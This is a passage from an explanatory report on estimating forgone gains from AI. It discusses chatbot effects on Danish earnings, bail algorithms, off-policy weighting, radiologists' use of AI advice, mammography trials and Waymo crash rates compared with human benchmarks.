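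More software also reached the public without attracting more use. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but each month's new apps together received roughly the same number of ratings in their first three months as before. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or users haven't found them. Their data also exclude software that companies build for internal use, and a count of new apps misses improvements to old ones.

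### Danish earnings and hours

If AI made workers much more productive, it might eventually raise their pay or change their hours. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for these effects by linking survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 to official records of their earnings, hours and jobs. Using difference-in-differences, they found average effects on earnings and hours close to zero, with confidence intervals that rule out effects larger than 2% by the end of 2024. Workers who used chatbots daily, or who reported saving more than an hour a day, showed no detectable effect either. Chatbot users did earn more than similar non-users, by about 9% if their employer encouraged use and 4% if it didn't, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The difference-in-differences estimates remove this earlier gap.

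The result also implies that non-users forwent less than 2% of their earnings on average by not using chatbots, if their pay would otherwise have moved in step with that of users. The estimate excludes any effect that reached both groups equally, for example if AI lowered pay throughout an occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard think a large effect of this kind is unlikely, partly because the 11 occupations kept a stable share of total Danish earnings and hours.

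AI could produce gains that don't show up in earnings or hours. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Their employers may have got more work for the same wages, or their customers may have got better service, but the study's records of company finances ended in 2022 and couldn't show this. Some of the saved time went on work that AI had created, such as checking its output. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work because of AI, much of it dealing with students' use of AI. Workers may also have overestimated the time they saved, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

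Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to change occupation after November 2022, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points more than those of other employed Danes. People who change jobs often get a raise anyway, so this doesn't establish that AI caused the difference. The records end before coding agents became common in 2025, and the effects may have grown since.

### Putting a value on the gap

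Multiplying a coverage gap by an average time saving would greatly overstate the forgone gain. Suppose an office spends 1,000 hours a week on tasks that AI could speed up but for which nobody uses it. Applying Anthropic's 80% time saving would put the forgone gain at 800 hours. But suppose legal limits and missing software rule out 400 of the 1,000 hours, and AI saves 30% of the rest after accounting for the time spent checking its work. The saving falls to 180 hours. If bottlenecks elsewhere in the work let only half of that time become extra output, the gain is 90 hours, before subtracting the cost of training and software.

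AI probably saves less time on tasks where it isn't yet used, because people tend to use it first where it helps most. Anthropic also mentions this selection effect. AI can even slow people down. Software tasks have high ratings, yet the experienced developers in METR's first trial took longer when they could use AI, so closing the coverage gap in their work would have reduced their output.

The coverage gap can also understate lost value, because O*NET lists the tasks people already do, and some of the benefit of AI comes from work that nobody would attempt without it. The gap is more useful for finding tasks to test. An employer could choose a task with a high rating and little recorded use, train a random half of the staff to do it with AI, and compare how much finished work each half produces.

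## Simulating other decisions from past records

An employer or a court that has never run an experiment may still have years of records of its decisions and their results. A policy simulation uses these records to estimate what would have happened under a decision rule that nobody followed, such as an algorithm's advice that people ignored. The feasible alternative in the formula for F is then a different way of deciding the same cases.

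### Bail and selective labels

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant awaits trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City court records to make the same prediction, and estimated how much better its decisions would have been than the judges'.

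The records have selective labels, meaning that they contain outcomes only for cases that the actual decision-maker treated in one way. They show whether a released defendant came back to court, but not whether a jailed defendant would have. An analyst can therefore look up what the algorithm would have prevented by jailing someone the judge released, but not what would have happened if it had released someone the judge jailed.

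Judges react to things that the records leave out, so it can be misleading to fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Suppose two men of the same age face the same charge and have the same criminal history. The judge releases the one who arrives with his family and employer and jails the other. If the jailed man was the greater risk, treating the two as equivalent makes the algorithm look better than it is.

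### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges release many more people than others. A defendant's judge depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants on average. The researchers could therefore start with the people whom lenient judges released, whose outcomes are all in the records, and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail as well.

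In an example with invented numbers, a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss a court date, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 do. The algorithm picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, and 7 of them missed a court date, according to the records. If the court had jailed these 10 too, 11 people would have missed a date, compared with 14 under the strict judge, with 20 people in jail in both cases. Relying on the strict judge's choices therefore forgoes a reduction of 3 missed court dates per 100 defendants.

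This comparison never needs the outcome of a jailed defendant, but it tests a limited alternative because the lenient judge still chooses the first 10 people to jail. For their headline results, Kleinberg and colleagues had the algorithm rank all the defendants afresh and filled in the missing outcomes using released defendants with similar records. They found that the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. A court could have had either gain in full or part of each. "Crime" in these results mostly means failing to appear in court. The judges jailed about a quarter of defendants, so a 41.9% cut would mean roughly 11 fewer people in jail per 100 defendants.

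The filled-in outcomes are the weakest part of the estimate. Comparing judges gives some evidence about defendants whom strict judges jail and lenient ones release, but very little about those whom nearly every judge jails.

Judges may also have aims that the algorithm ignores. A judge who worries most about violence might release a defendant who is likely to miss his court date and jail one who is more likely to appear but more dangerous, and the simulation would count both choices as mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues found that every category of crime fell under the algorithm, including violent crime, and that it could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. These findings answer the most obvious versions of the objection, but they don't cover everything a judge might consider, such as whether a defendant would lose a job or the care of a child. The simulation also assumes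 that courts would do what the algorithm recommends.

### Weighting each recorded outcome

When the records include outcomes for every kind of choice, analysts can use a more general method. Suppose case i has recorded details xᵢ, the decision-maker made choice aᵢ, and the outcome was yᵢ. Write p for the probability that the actual decision-maker makes a given choice in such a case and q for the probability that the alternative rule makes it. The estimated average outcome under the alternative is

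$$\hat V_q=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{q(a_i\mid x_i)}{p(a_i\mid x_i)}\,y_i$$

The ratio q/p is the weight of the case. If the alternative would make a choice twice as often as the decision-maker did, each recorded example of that choice counts twice. Choices that the alternative would never make get a weight of zero.

Suppose a hospital divides its scans between an AI tool and its doctors, partly at random. It gives clear scans to the AI half the time and blurred scans to the AI 20% of the time. The alternative is to give every clear scan to the AI and every blurred scan to a doctor. The hospital has four records, with a result of 1 for a correct reading and 0 for a wrong one:

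| Scan | Read by | p | q | Weight | Result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, clear | AI | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, clear | Doctor | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, blurred | Doctor | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 4, blurred | AI | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The actual accuracy is 3/4, or 75%. The estimated accuracy of the alternative is (2 + 1.25)/4, or about 81%, so the estimated forgone gain is about 6 percentage points. Four scans are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same for a larger sample.

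The weights correct only for differences that the records capture. If staff give the AI the easiest-looking clear scans, but every clear scan is recorded simply as "clear", the AI's results will look better than they should and the weights can't fix this. The hospital avoids the problem by setting the probabilities itself and using them to make each choice at random.

### Overlap

The method fails when the hospital rarely made the choice that the alternative requires. Suppose the hospital had given only 1% of clear scans to the AI, and scan 1 was one of them. Its weight would be 1/0.01 = 100, and the estimate would be (100 + 1.25)/4 = 25.3, or 2,530% of readings correct. If a doctor had read scan 1 instead, as would happen 99 times out of 100, the estimate would be 1.25/4, or 31%. The estimate would still be right on average over many repetitions, but the hospital has only one set of records.

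Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by four keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%, but it doesn't make up for the missing evidence. Scan 1 then has almost 99% of the total weight, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how that one reading turned out.

If the hospital had never given a clear scan to the AI, the records would contain no such cases to weight. A sound estimate therefore requires overlap, which means that every choice the alternative would make was sometimes made in similar recorded cases. p must be above zero wherever q is, and in practice well above zero. Without overlap, analysts can at best give bounds on the answer. Bail records, however many there are, lack overlap for any defendant whom an algorithm would release and every judge would jail.

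A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. The analyst first uses the model to predict the result of the alternative's choice in every case, including cases where the decision-maker chose differently. The analyst then measures the model's errors in cases where the recorded choice matches the alternative's, and uses the weighted errors to correct the average prediction. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the probabilities are right, hence the name, but it can be wrong if both are wrong.

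In the example, suppose the model predicts that the AI reads 90% of clear scans correctly and doctors read 70% of blurred ones correctly. The average prediction for the alternative is 80%, and adding the weighted errors on scans 1 and 3 raises it to 94%. If the hospital had given only 1% of clear scans to the AI, the doubly robust estimate would be 339%. That is still impossible, though far closer to a possible answer than 2,530%. A prediction model therefore reduces the error caused by poor overlap but does not remove it.

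### How radiologists combine AI advice with their own judgement

An experiment can create overlap by having people decide the same cases in every way the analyst wants to compare. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) did this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw an X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, estimates the probability of each medical condition from the X-ray.

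Hospital records would have had selective labels here too, since doctors follow up only the conditions they suspect, and many chest conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues instead asked five chest specialists to assess every patient and used their average judgement as the correct answer. Some radiologists read the same X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings to forget the earlier ones. Their assessments moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. This is good evidence that Holland's condition of causal transience held.

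The AI alone agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Showing its predictions to the radiologists moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. The advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when the AI was unsure. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

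To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists update their beliefs:

$$\log O_{\text{with AI}}=b\,\log L_{\text{AI}}+d\,\log O_{\text{alone}}$$

O is the radiologist's estimate of the odds that the condition is present, and L is the strength of the AI's evidence. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only what the AI adds to what she already knows. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own.

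They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 60%. The AI's prediction is 30%. Since that is three times the normal rate, she takes it as further evidence of disease, and with the fitted values her estimate rises to 67%. But the AI's lower prediction is based on the same shadow, so it may well be a reason to lower her estimate. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that this mistake led radiologists to adjust their estimates in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, seeing the AI's prediction raised their average error by 4.2 percentage points.

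### Dividing the cases between radiologists and AI

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own reading, a hospital might do better to assign each case to one or the other. Agarwal and colleagues simulated a rule that uses the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist who can see the prediction. The rule minimises the combined cost of diagnostic errors and radiologists' time, which they valued at $10 a case. They inferred from the radiologists' own decisions that a false alarm was half as bad as a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, unaided radiologists made errors as bad as 12.4 missed diagnoses per 100 cases. The version of the rule with the least harmful errors did better than this and also saved $4.90 of radiologists' time per case.

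The best way to divide the cases depends on how much a missed diagnosis costs. If it costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If the cost is high enough, a radiologist should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI, and the potential gain would be larger. But that gain is a questionable baseline for F, because nobody has shown that training can get radiologists to do this. To divide the cases, a hospital would need only software it could install and permission to let the AI decide some cases alone.

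The simulation assumes that radiologists would read their share of the cases the same way they did in the experiment. But a radiologist who knows that the AI has handled the easy scans may expect disease in the rest and raise more false alarms. The rule also applies to one condition at a time, while a real X-ray can show several. The 227 radiologists had only a short introduction to CheXpert, and radiologists who have used a tool for years might combine its advice with their own judgement better.

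### Rejected alerts in a working hospital system

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) provides some evidence on long-term use of AI. It covers 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists in a health system that introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's alerts in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate stayed about the same. When the AI found no embolism, they agreed 97% of the time.

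Whether the rejected alerts were forgone gains, and whether the fall in rejections from 30% to 12% was progress, depends on how many alerts were false. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which such algorithms detected 88% of embolisms and correctly cleared 86% of scans without one. If 150 of every 1,000 scans showed an embolism, an algorithm with that accuracy would flag 132 of them, plus 119 scans without one. A perfect radiologist would then reject 47% of the alerts, and one who rejected only 12% would be accepting many false alarms. The hospitals' tool may be more accurate than the pooled figures, in which case the fall could reflect radiologists learning to trust it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the trend fits either learning or automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine.

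Later scans don't easily show whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Of 35,896 patients, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had first diagnosed an embolism and the AI had not, both found none in 54% of the later scans. The AI may have been right the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. The 3.8% of patients who had another scan are also unusual, so selective labels affect this evidence too.

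Mortality at 30 days, 90 days and one year was roughly unchanged after the AI arrived. This is reassuring about large harms but is weak evidence about moderate benefits. Embolism kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of those who get appropriate treatment. If the AI led to 5 more correct diagnoses per 1,000 scans, it would save about one life, an effect that a simple before-and-after comparison could easily miss. Scans rose by 16% over the period and the average radiologist's monthly number nearly doubled, so the AI may have helped radiologists handle more work at the same level of safety. The study is descriptive. Planned follow-up work would estimate causal effects from the staggered introduction of the tool and the near-random assignment of patients to radiologists, much as Kleinberg and colleagues used the assignment of judges.

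### Why a hospital might refuse a tool that helps patients

In the radiology experiment, gains disappeared because people misused the advice. A hospital can also forgo a gain without making any mistake about the tool, as Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, show with an illustrative calculation about cancer scans. Here are their probabilities as numbers of patients per 1,000, with the value of each outcome to the hospital:

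| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found | 145 | 160 | 2 |
| Cancer missed | 55 | 40 | −10 |
| False alarm | 180 | 160 | −1 |
| Healthy patient cleared | 620 | 640 | 1 |

Multiplying each number by its value and dividing by 1,000 gives an expected utility of 0.18 per patient without AI and 0.40 with it. The AI prevents 15 missed cancers and 20 false alarms, so patients are better off.

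The 15 is a net figure. With AI, doctors find 25 cancers they would have missed alone and miss 10 they would have found. Lehner and Yeo suppose that a missed cancer leads to a review, which discovers 80% of the time that the doctor would have been right without the AI. The hospital then faces a lawsuit and an accusation that the doctor deferred to a machine, at a cost of 30 on the same scale. A cancer found thanks to the AI brings good publicity worth 5, but only 1% of these cases come to light, because nobody investigates a correct diagnosis. Adding these effects, together with two smaller ones for changes in false alarms, gives

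$$0.400-0.24825=0.15175$$

This is below 0.18, so the hospital does better by refusing the tool. Nearly all of the deduction (0.24) comes from the 10 new misses.

The result is sensitive to the invented numbers. All else equal, the hospital should accept the tool if reviews trace fewer than about 71% of these misses to the AI, or if each one costs less than about 26.5. Lehner and Yeo point out that experts tend to overestimate how often they would have been right alone, especially once they know the answer. A hospital that relies on its doctors' estimates would therefore expect more of these misses than actually occur.

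The refusal results in 15 missed cancers per 1,000, and training doctors to use the tool better might not change the decision. Even if the AI's overall accuracy improved, the hospital could still be worse off as long as some of the remaining errors were ones its doctors would have avoided. Richens and colleagues' distinction between harm and benefit matters here because the hospital pays for the harm and gets little of the benefit.

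### What happened when judges got a risk score

Policy simulations usually assume that people will follow the new rule. In 2011, Kentucky made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions, which let researchers compare expectations with practice. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased releases. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits, and missed court dates and pretrial crime both increased.

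Kentucky's experience tests the assumption that courts would follow the tool's recommendations, and that assumption failed badly. It doesn't directly test Kleinberg and colleagues' predictions, because Kentucky didn't use their algorithm. The increase in missed court dates is less surprising. The New York simulation held crime constant by releasing some people judges had jailed and jailing some they had released. But a court that only releases more people should expect some of them to miss their dates.

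Kentucky later removed the judge from some decisions by automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimates that this programme cut total hours in detention by 43%. Court non-appearance rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrest before trial rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The 43% is not directly comparable with the 41.9% simulated in New York, because one is a share of hours and the other a share of people, and Kentucky's reduction came with more missed court dates. Albright's result is still some evidence that reductions of this size are possible in practice. It also suggests that a rule changes outcomes more when it takes effect without a judge's approval.

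Taking away judges' discretion also discards anything useful they know that the algorithm doesn't. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, while the other 10% did better. A simulation in which the algorithm always decides would therefore include most of the available gain but not what the better 10% add. Full automation would forgo that additional gain if a court could identify those judges in advance and let only them override the algorithm.

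### Cancers that AI would have found

Claims about breast screening often rest on a simpler kind of simulation. Researchers take old mammograms from women who developed cancer after a normal screening result, run an AI on them and count how many cancers it marks. If it marks the right place on 30 of 100 mammograms, that does not by itself show that AI would have found 30% of the missed cancers.

That conclusion assumes that a radiologist would have acted on each mark, but the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave AI evidence far less weight than their own. It also leaves out healthy women with similar marks on their mammograms, who would have had to come back for unnecessary tests. And a sample of only missed cancers can't show which cancers the radiologists would find and the AI would miss, which is a serious gap if the hospital plans to replace one of two human readers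 with the AI.

MASAI, a Swedish trial, tested actual use by randomly assigning 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI selected one or two readers for each mammogram and helped the radiologists look for cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026) reports the final results for interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

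Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers in its group, compared with 73.8% in the standard group, and both groups had a specificity of 98.5%. These figures are enough to work out roughly how many cancers screening found, so that both effects are in the same units:

| Per 100,000 women | AI-supported | Standard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 640 | 496 | 144 more |
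| Interval cancers | 155 | 176 | 21 fewer |

The 144 additional cancers are a 29% increase. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports the same increase in the trial's earlier results, though its headline is misleading because interval cancers are by definition the ones that screening didn't find. There were only 21 fewer interval cancers, with a confidence interval from about 62 fewer to 32 more. If each additional cancer found at screening would otherwise have appeared within two years, interval cancers would have fallen by close to 144. Some of the additional cancers were probably slow-growing ones that the next screening round would have found, and some might never have caused illness. Counting all 144 as forgone by women in the standard group would measure cancers found rather than what the women care about, which is the harm that earlier treatment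 prevents.

The trial's result is consistent with the hypothetical claim that AI would have found 30% of missed cancers. That would give a ratio of 0.70, which is inside the confidence interval, though a claim of 40% would fall outside it. Retrospective studies usually suggest adding AI to two human readers, but in MASAI the Swedish screening programme used it to reduce radiologists' reading work by 44%. Keeping two readers for every mammogram alongside AI might have found more cancers, but the trial had no group that could show how many.

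## Driverless cars and the crashes they did not prevent

Analysts estimate how many crashes driverless cars prevent by comparing their crash rate with a human benchmark, the rate at which people crash in similar conditions. They rely on this comparison because nobody has randomly assigned journeys to driverless cars and human drivers. The gap between the two rates is the realised gain per mile. Multiplying that gap by the miles people still drive gives an estimate of the forgone gain. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its mileage.

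### How analysts build a human benchmark

Until June 2025, US rules required companies to report any physical contact involving an automated car. People usually have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) shows how much this difference affects comparisons between automated cars and human drivers. The study comes from researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. From July 2021 to December 2024, Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel had 372 crashes of any kind in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 83% higher than the human rate counting all its crashes, but 68% lower counting only the 64 that a reasonable person would have reported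 to the police.

People also fail to report some crashes that they should. Waymo uses a government estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so it counts every 100 reported crashes as 147. It makes this correction only for its broadest measure, crashes with any reported injury. Without the correction, the reduction on that measure would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The two rates must also count the same thing. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A taxi company's record resembles the second rate, because it counts only the company's own cars and their mileage. In the US in 2022 there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing a driverless fleet with the first number would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

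Finally, the human miles have to come from similar places. Waymo starts with police and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways. It then weights each area by how much its own cars drive there:

$$b=\sum_j s_j h_j$$

Here sⱼ is the share of Waymo's miles in area j and hⱼ is the human crash rate there. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving in the centre, their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre should be compared with a human benchmark of 4.8.

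The choice of area has a large effect in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not weight it towards the streets where Waymo drives. They warn that the official mileage for San Francisco changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of an error.

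### Waymo's figures to June 2026

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the benchmark predicts, or 55 fewer. Those two numbers are enough to recover the counts behind them. With E for the expected number and O for the observed number, and using Waymo's unrounded 94.8%,

$$E=\frac{55}{0.948}\approx 58,\qquad O=58-55=3$$

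Multiplying the mileage by the benchmark in each city gives nearly the same total, with a small difference from rounding:

| Area | Miles (millions) | Benchmark per million miles | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.10 | 9 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.39 | 32 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 2 | 0 |

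Three events is a small count, but 58 were expected, so the difference is hard to attribute to chance. A 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99% if the benchmark is exactly right.

San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles and more than half of the expected crashes. If its true benchmark were half as high, the expected total would fall from 58 to about 42. The reduction would still be 93%, but the number of crashes prevented would fall from 55 to 39. So the percentage is much less sensitive to errors in the benchmark than the count is.

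Waymo includes crashes regardless of who caused them. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* describes a collision in which, according to Waymo, a truck going over 80 mph hit one of its cars at a traffic light and pushed it into a second Waymo. One person suffered life-threatening injuries. Because Waymo counts vehicles, a collision like this can add two to a total as small as three. The Los Angeles total of zero may also rise. *Waymo Critically Injures Driver in Crash* (2026) reports that a collision with a Waymo there critically injured a driver in July, a few weeks after the data end.

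### Why one study finds 95% and another 68%

The two percentages cover different kinds of crashes. Waymo's 95% is for crashes that caused a death or an incapacitating injury, whereas the 68% from IIHS is for all crashes serious enough to report to the police, including those that only damaged a car.

Teoh and colleagues read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. They were sure about 25 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes and marked the other 39 as "maybe". Their estimate of a 68% reduction (95% interval 60% to 75%) counts all 64. Counting only the 25 would raise it to 88%. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that result is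 based on only two crashes.

Both analyses also give results for crashes with an injury of any severity, which allows a closer comparison:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo, to June 2026 | Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Driverless Waymo cars | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |
| Crashes prevented | 3.10 | 1.21 |

The agreement between 82% and 81% is good evidence for the percentage, because the researchers handled unreported crashes differently. But Waymo's figures imply two and a half times as many prevented crashes per mile. A forgone gain is a number of crashes, so estimates of it differ by the same factor. The IIHS study is also not completely independent, since it relies on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports that the companies submit.

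Driverless cars may reduce severe crashes more than minor ones because they can't do much about drivers who hit them from behind. In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, from an expected 404 to 15. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, from 169 to 88, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers, while other vehicles ran into them 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance.

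Rear-end crashes make up a larger share of all crashes even though their rate fell, because the total crash rate fell by more. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a type of crash makes up a smaller share when its rate falls by more than the total. An analyst with crash reports but no mileage data would see only that the share of rear-end crashes grew.

### From crashes prevented to crashes forgone

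If people drive m million miles that driverless cars could have driven, the forgone safety gain is

$$F=m\,(h-w)$$

where h is the human crash rate and w is the driverless one. Waymo's serious-injury figures give h = 58/271.3, or about 0.21 per million miles, and w = 3/271.3, or about 0.01. For 100 million miles driven by people, that means 21 serious crashes, of which about 20 would not have happened with Waymo's cars. The interval for w barely affects the answer, which stays between 18 and 21.

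Waymo (2026) estimates that its service, which drives more than 4 million miles a week, prevents one serious crash every eight days. At that rate, suspending the whole service for two months would result in about seven more serious crashes, if passengers travelled the same distance in human-driven cars instead.

These estimates assume that the two rates would stay the same on the additional miles. That is reasonable for another 100 million miles on the same streets in Phoenix, but less so the more the miles differ from those Waymo has driven.

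### Weather, roads and speed

Waymo says its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its crash record nor its benchmark covers driving in snow. Its cars also drive outside the five areas in the analysis. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports that a human driver rear-ended a Waymo in Denver as it yielded to a pedestrian. Denver gets snow, so results from there could eventually cover driving in those conditions.

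The comparison also leaves out freeways. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on interstates and freeways. Waymo now has some freeway mileage, but too little to report results. New kinds of road can also expose new faults. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026).

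Even on ordinary streets, the speeds differ. Among the crashes Teoh and colleagues compared, 48% of Waymo's happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers'. No Waymo crash happened where the limit was above 45 mph, but 20% of the human ones did. The limit is missing for about a quarter of the human crashes, and nobody has mileage by speed limit, so the researchers couldn't calculate a crash rate for each limit. Some of the 68% may therefore come from slower streets rather than better driving. Waymo's weighting by area partly corrects for this, but a single area can contain both quiet streets and fast ones. Time of day probably biases the comparison in the other direction. Waymo had 41% of its crashes in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, which suggests that it does more of its driving at night, when crash rates are higher.

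Some dangers don't appear in crash counts. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company updated its software in November 2025. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the federal regulator then opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents came after it. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to w, but the same behaviour could injure a child if it continues over enough miles.

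The result doesn't transfer to every driverless system. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found, from less than a million driverless miles, that Waymo's competitor Cruise had a significantly higher crash rate than human drivers. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-source system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver.

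### Cost and the journeys replaced

A driverless taxi is a feasible alternative only for someone who can get one at a price they would pay. Money spent on driverless taxis might also prevent more crashes if spent on something else. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving the latest generation of cars. Waymo's claim rate was 8% of the first group's and 10% of the second's, which implies that people in newer cars already had about a fifth fewer claims than drivers overall. Someone choosing between a new car and a driverless taxi therefore forgoes less safety by driving than the comparison with drivers overall suggests.

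The forgone gain also depends on how people would otherwise have travelled. A taxi that replaces a drunk driver prevents more harm than one that replaces a careful driver, and one that replaces a train journey may prevent none. Driverless taxis travel empty between passengers. If they needed 150 million miles to replace 100 million miles of private driving, they would have 1.7 serious crashes instead of 1.1 and still prevent nearly 20. At the IIHS rates, the number of police-reportable crashes prevented would fall from 278 to 214.

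A journey that people would not otherwise have made adds some risk of a crash, however safe the car. But if a driverless taxi replaces a private car and crashes 80% less often per mile, it could drive up to five times as far before it caused more crashes than it prevented. Waymo argues that, because its crash rates are more than 80% below the human ones, its service could cause a net increase in crashes only if it raised total driving by more than 80%, but that threshold doesn't follow from the crash rates.

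Empty cars also reduce injuries because they have nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS data, about half of the Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty, and 81% of the crashes involving empty cars damaged only property, compared with 55% for occupied cars. This accounts for some of the reduction in injuries but probably not most of it, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

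### Why estimates of deaths are weaker

Fatal crashes are rare even among human drivers. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 of them over 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about one fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but human drivers would also have had none over that distance about a third of the time.

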